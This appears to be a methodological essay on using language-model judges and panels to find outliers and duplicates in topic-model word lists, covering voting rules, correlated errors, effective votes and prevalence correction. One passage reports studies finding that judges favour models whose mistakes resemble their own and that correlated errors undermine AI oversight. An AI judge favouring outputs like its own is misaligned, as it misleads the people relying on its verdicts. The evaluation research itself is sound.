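|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.70 | 1.34 | 2.33 | 1.46 |
| ProdLDA | 1.21 | 1.24 | 2.38 | 1.61 |
| CombinedTM | 0.75 | 1.40 | 2.23 | 1.46 |
| BERTopic | 0.84 | 1.42 | 2.14 | 1.47 |

The topic model with the fewest outliers depends on the judge. Mistral found the fewest in LDA's topics, Llama in ProdLDA's and Qwen in BERTopic's. ProdLDA came first by Llama's count and last by the other two. Averaging the judges' counts doesn't settle the ranking, because it leaves three of the four topic models within 0.01 of one another. The duplicate counts also put a different model first for each judge: ProdLDA for Mistral, CombinedTM for Llama and LDA for Qwen.

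Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. Llama's four outlier counts are within 0.2 of each other, and Tan and D'Souza don't report how much the counts varied over their ten runs of each topic model. If three judges each picked one of four topic models at random, all three picks would differ 37.5 per cent of the time.

The same judges agreed much more when they rated coherence on a scale from 1 to 3. All three gave BERTopic the highest average and ProdLDA the lowest. A user who relied on Llama's outlier count would choose ProdLDA, the model Llama rated least coherent.

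### What a vote gains if errors are unrelated

Tan and D'Souza conclude from their planted tests that users need several judges, but they report each judge separately and don't test a combined verdict. The simplest combination is a vote that counts a word as an outlier if at least two of the three judges flag it. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the vote finds a planted word with probability:

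ab + ac + bc − 2abc

Here a, b and c are the three detection rates. For newsgroup outliers (77, 81 and 90 per cent), the vote would find 92 per cent, slightly more than Qwen alone. For newsgroup duplicates (37, 81 and 84 per cent), it would find 79 per cent, fewer than either Llama or Qwen alone. In the agricultural abstracts, the vote would likewise find more outliers than Qwen (95 per cent against 93) but fewer duplicates (70 per cent against 81).

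A user can check in advance whether a weak judge will make the vote worse than the best judge alone. A judge's odds are its detection rate divided by its miss rate. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the vote finds more than the best judge only if the product of the other two judges' odds exceeds the best judge's odds. For outliers, Mistral's odds of 3.3 times Llama's 4.3 is about 14, well above Qwen's 9. For duplicates, the product is 2.5, below Qwen's 5.3. Mistral would have to find more than 55 per cent of the duplicates, instead of 37, for the vote to beat Qwen.

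The voting rule also affects false alarms. Under a flag-if-any rule, one judge's flag is enough, so the panel finds more defects than any of its members but also raises more false alarms. A flag-if-most rule requires a majority, which suppresses errors that only one judge makes. The next table applies these rules to the newsgroup topics. It uses the false-alarm rates estimated earlier by counting every flag on an unaltered list as wrong, and it again assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated.

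| Rule | Outliers found | Sound words flagged | Duplicates found | False partners named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 90% | 21% | 84% | 14% |
| Any of the three | 99.6% | 37% | 98% | 58% |
| At least two | 92% | 5% | 79% | 14% |
| All three | 56% | 0.2% | 25% | 1% |

The flag-if-any rule would find nearly every planted outlier, but it would also flag almost four sound words in a typical ten-word topic. For outliers, the majority rule matches Qwen's detection rate with a quarter of the false alarms. For duplicates, it finds fewer than Qwen and doesn't appear to reduce false alarms. That comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because many false alarms would disappear if two judges had to name the same partner for the anchor. Judges that pair words wrongly often choose different partners.

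### Judges that make the same mistakes

The figures for outliers depend heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are unrelated. If Llama instead missed every word that Qwen misses, and Mistral missed every word that Llama misses, at least two judges would find a word only when Llama did. The vote would then find 81 per cent of outliers, and the user would do better with Qwen alone.

Most real panels fall between these extremes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, uses a model of voting in which the judges are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated. If p is each judge's accuracy and ρ is the correlation, the majority of three is right with probability:

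p × [p + ρ(1 − p)] × [3 − ρ − 2p(1 − ρ)] / (1 + ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 when the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when all three judges fail on the same items, in which case the formula reduces to p. In the trading data, ρ was 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 64.9 per cent expected if the errors had been unrelated.

The three newsgroup judges found an average of 83 per cent of outliers. With that average, the formula gives 92 per cent for a vote with unrelated errors, 88 per cent with a correlation of 0.2 and 85 per cent with a correlation of 0.4. A correlation of only about 0.08 is enough to bring the vote down to Qwen's 90 per cent. These figures are approximate because the three judges aren't equally good.

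Language models' errors are usually far more correlated than that. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using three strong judges from three companies therefore doesn't guarantee three independent judgments.

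Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of agreement that accounts for accuracy. The measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). BERTopic relies on a language model, so the three judges' agreement that it was the most coherent might partly reflect a shared preference, though the study covered answers to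 questions rather than word lists.

The topic studies also show signs of shared errors. Every voting rule in the table above would have confirmed the four small judges' probable mistakes about "soda" and "clipper".

### A panel tested on planted errors

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a planted test of a panel of judges. Zhou and Lin planted errors in short factual claims by changing a number or replacing a name with a plausible alternative. They made 300 altered claims of each kind and kept 300 correct claims for comparison. Three small judges (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model) then marked each claim as factual or not, with no reference text.

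The table restates their results as detection and false-alarm rates.

| Planted error | Rule | Errors detected | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | At least two judges flag | 57% | 42% |
| Wrong number | Any judge flags | 80% | 73% |
| Wrong name | At least two judges flag | 88% | 36% |
| Wrong name | Any judge flags | 97% | 61% |

The looser rule found more errors but also raised many more false alarms. For wrong names, d′ was about 1.5 under both rules, so changing the rule only moved the panel's criterion. For wrong numbers, d′ was about 0.4 under the majority rule and 0.2 under the looser one, so the panel could barely separate wrong claims from correct ones under either rule.

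The judges' misses correlated at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Even among errors that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect, all three judges missed the same wrong number 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were unrelated, and the same wrong name 18 times as often. Rechecking only the claims on which judges disagreed therefore left 20 per cent of the wrong numbers undetected.

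Giving the judges evidence helped far more than changing the voting rule. When Zhou and Lin showed them a trusted reference for each claim, the majority vote caught every planted error and flagged no correct claims. This is a best case, because the references directly contradicted the errors, but it suggests that judging of topic lists could be improved easily by showing the judge a few documents containing the doubtful word. For example, posts about Berkeley's file archive would give a judge good reason to accept "soda", whereas two more judges without the posts might only repeat the mistake of rejecting it.

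### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers can express the loss from shared errors as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

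Two studies from September 2026 extend these measurements. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a much larger panel on similar tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared small open models with leading commercial ones.

| Study | Panel | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 2.2 to 2.5 |
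| Li and colleagues | 32 judges | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 commercial and 5 small open models | 3.8 |

The three strong commercial judges were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made so many of the same errors that together they counted as fewer than two independent votes. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more varied but didn't always make the panel more accurate. On the same 400 items, the vote of the three commercial judges was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel of eleven. The number of effective votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict the accuracy of a vote.

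Kohli compared the accuracy of the panel of nine with that of the best single judge on three sets of 1,000 items. The panel scored 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 per cent, while the best judge on each set scored 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task with fixed answers, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

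A unanimous verdict was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items in the first set and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those items. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been unrelated.

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, relied on agreement among language models. In three cases, two repetitions of a human evaluation contradicted each other, and each time several groups of models agreed strongly with the same repetition. They took this as a sign that the other repetition was wrong. The original human evaluation also agreed with the repetition the models favored, which supports their reading. Without it, agreement among the models would have been weak evidence, because models with the same bias would also agree.

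Correlated votes can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two sets of responses were statistically significant only when they counted every vote as a separate observation. If three judges each rate 100 topics from each of two topic models, the comparison therefore has 100 observations per model, not 300.

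### When combining judges does help

A panel of models did better than a single model in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The task was to pick out the rare bad texts among mostly good ones, which resembles looking for defects in mostly sound topics. The models also did better overall than crowdworkers. But panels of cheap models agreed less well with careful judgements by developers than panels of leading models did.

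This result is compatible with the disappointing ones, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best. Kohli makes this point about an earlier study that favoured panels after comparing them with the average judge. A panel may still help a user who doesn't know which judge is best, because it reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. It is less necessary for this purpose if the user has run a planted test with clean controls.

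Choosing judges whose errors differ can make a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. The new panels were still 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the replaced judges had mostly duplicated one another's errors.

Combining a language model with a different kind of check can help more than combining several language models. In Ghafouri's clinical experiment, the best single judge had a paired discrimination of 0.81, and combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85. A majority vote of the judges caught 87 per cent of the planted errors and a rule-based program caught 71 per cent, but flagging a record when either method flagged it caught 97 per cent. The majority vote caught every wrong code, while the program caught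 none, but the program caught 70 per cent of misreported values, compared with only 35 per cent for the majority vote.

The program could not raise false alarms in this test, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct records. In ordinary use, it would probably raise some. For topic lists, the equivalent would be a dictionary to catch nonwords and a program that strips word endings to find pairs such as "pray" and "prayer".

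A different kind of judge doesn't always make different errors, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A judge's design is a poor guide to which errors it shares with another judge, so users have to measure the overlap on test lists.

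### Correcting one judge's count

A judge that makes many errors can still give a good estimate of how common a defect is, if its error rates are known. Suppose a judge finds 90 per cent of topics with an outlier and wrongly flags 20 per cent of topics without one. If 40 of 200 topics have an outlier, it will flag 36 of those and 32 of the other 160, for a total of 68. The user sees only that the judge flagged 34 per cent of topics. Working backwards gives the true share:

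true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They usually write it as (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here sensitivity means the detection rate rather than d′, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

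The correction can reconcile judges that seem to disagree. In the clinical experiment, Gemma had a detection rate of 85 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, while the larger gpt-oss model had rates of 96 and 14 per cent. If 5 per cent of records were faulty, Gemma would flag about 7 per cent of them and gpt-oss about 18 per cent. The correction would give an estimate of 5 per cent for both judges.

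The corrected figure applies only to the total. In the 200-topic example, the judge was right about 36 of the 68 topics it flagged, and the formula can't identify which ones. A user who wants to delete outliers still needs correct verdicts on individual words.

The correction also cannot change which topic model wins if the same two rates apply to every model, because it subtracts the same number from each count and divides by the same number. The three judges would therefore still pick three different winners. The ranking can change if the tester measures the rates separately for each topic model. For example, if the judge flags 34 per cent of topics from each of two models but has a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent for one and 12 per cent for the other, the true shares are 20 and 28 per cent.

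The counts in the first study show why a user needs clean controls. Qwen flagged an average of 2.11 of every ten words in newsgroup topics from the 50-topic models, and it found 90 per cent of planted outliers. The corrected count would be 1.9 outliers per topic if the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, 1.4 if it were 10 per cent, and 0.2 if it were 20 per cent. Tan and D'Souza didn't measure that rate, so any of these counts could be right.

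### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so when the two rates are close, a small error in the flagged share becomes a large error in the result. For example, a judge might flag 60 per cent of defective topics and 56 per cent of sound ones. If it flags 57 per cent of a collection, the formula gives a true defective share of 25 per cent. If it flags 58 per cent, the result is 50 per cent, and if it flags 55 per cent, the result is −25 per cent, which is impossible. Ghafouri's judges had detection and false-alarm rates that were close together when they saw only the agent's final answer.

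Even a good judge's corrected count has a wide margin of error, because the error rates are themselves estimates. The approximate margin is:

1.96 × √[ f(1 − f)/N + t²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/n₂ ] / (d − a)

Here f is the flagged share among N topics, t is the corrected share, d is the detection rate measured on n₁ altered lists, and a is the false-alarm rate measured on n₂ clean lists. For the judge that flagged 68 of 200 topics, with 100 test lists of each kind, the margin is 13 percentage points, so the true share could be from 7 to 33 per cent. Testing 400 clean lists instead of 100 would reduce the margin to 11 points, but testing 400 altered lists instead would leave it at 13, because defects are uncommon in this example and most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

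The formula also assumes that the judge finds natural defects as often as planted ones. If it found 65 per cent of natural outliers instead of 90, the true share in the example would be 31 per cent instead of 20.

One way around this is to measure the judge's errors on natural material. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use a small set of human labels to correct a model's labels on the rest. It also proposes choosing the items for people to label by drawing 20 random sets and keeping the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement over the whole collection. This required about a third fewer human labels than purely random choice. But the method estimates how closely a judge's scores follow human scores, so a random sample is still safer for measuring detection and false-alarm rates.

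### Choosing between one judge, several judges and people

One judge is enough if it has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate for the defect in question, and if it performs similarly on a sample of natural defects from the same collection. Correcting the count multiplies the uncertainty in the flagged share by roughly 1.4 when the two rates differ by 0.7, and by roughly 2 when they differ by 0.5. If the difference is smaller than 0.5, a better judge or a clearer question will usually help more than a correction.

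A user who cares about several kinds of defect may need a different judge for each. In the second study, using Gemma-large for nonwords and outliers and Llama-large for duplicates would give an average detection rate of 96 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the best single judge. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because some of the top scores were partly due to luck. Using separate judges also makes sense only where the difference between them exceeds the margin of error. Llama-large's lead on duplicates does, but Gemma-large's lead on outliers does not.

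Before using a panel, the tester should run the voting procedure on the altered and clean lists as if it were one judge. This measures the vote's detection and false-alarm rates directly, with no assumption about shared errors, and the user can put those rates into the correction formula. The tester should choose the voting rule on one half of the lists and report its results on the other half. A simple majority is a sensible starting point. When Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose among four rules for each of eight new collections, their method selected a simple majority every time.

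A panel also shouldn't include a judge that helped to build or tune the topic model. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used a language-model judge to reorder search results and then graded them with the same judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but human assessors gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote of several models, leaving out any related to the system under test, and keeping human assessors as an independent check.

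Human readers are needed when judges with similar test results prefer different topic models, or when the lists contain specialised words that the judges may all misread. People also make the same errors as each other, but less often than language models do. Kohli estimated that ten people gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where nine language models gave 2.2 to 2.5. The readers should see a random sample of topics, including some on which the judges agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors like "soda".

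Even careful readers may not be able to tell the leading models apart by their outlier counts. If the number of outliers per topic typically varies by about one word around its average, and readers check 100 topics from each of two models, the difference between the models' averages has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 words per topic. LDA, CombinedTM and BERTopic differed by less than that in every judge's counts. A user can then treat the models as tied on outliers and choose on other grounds, such as how well their topics match the documents.
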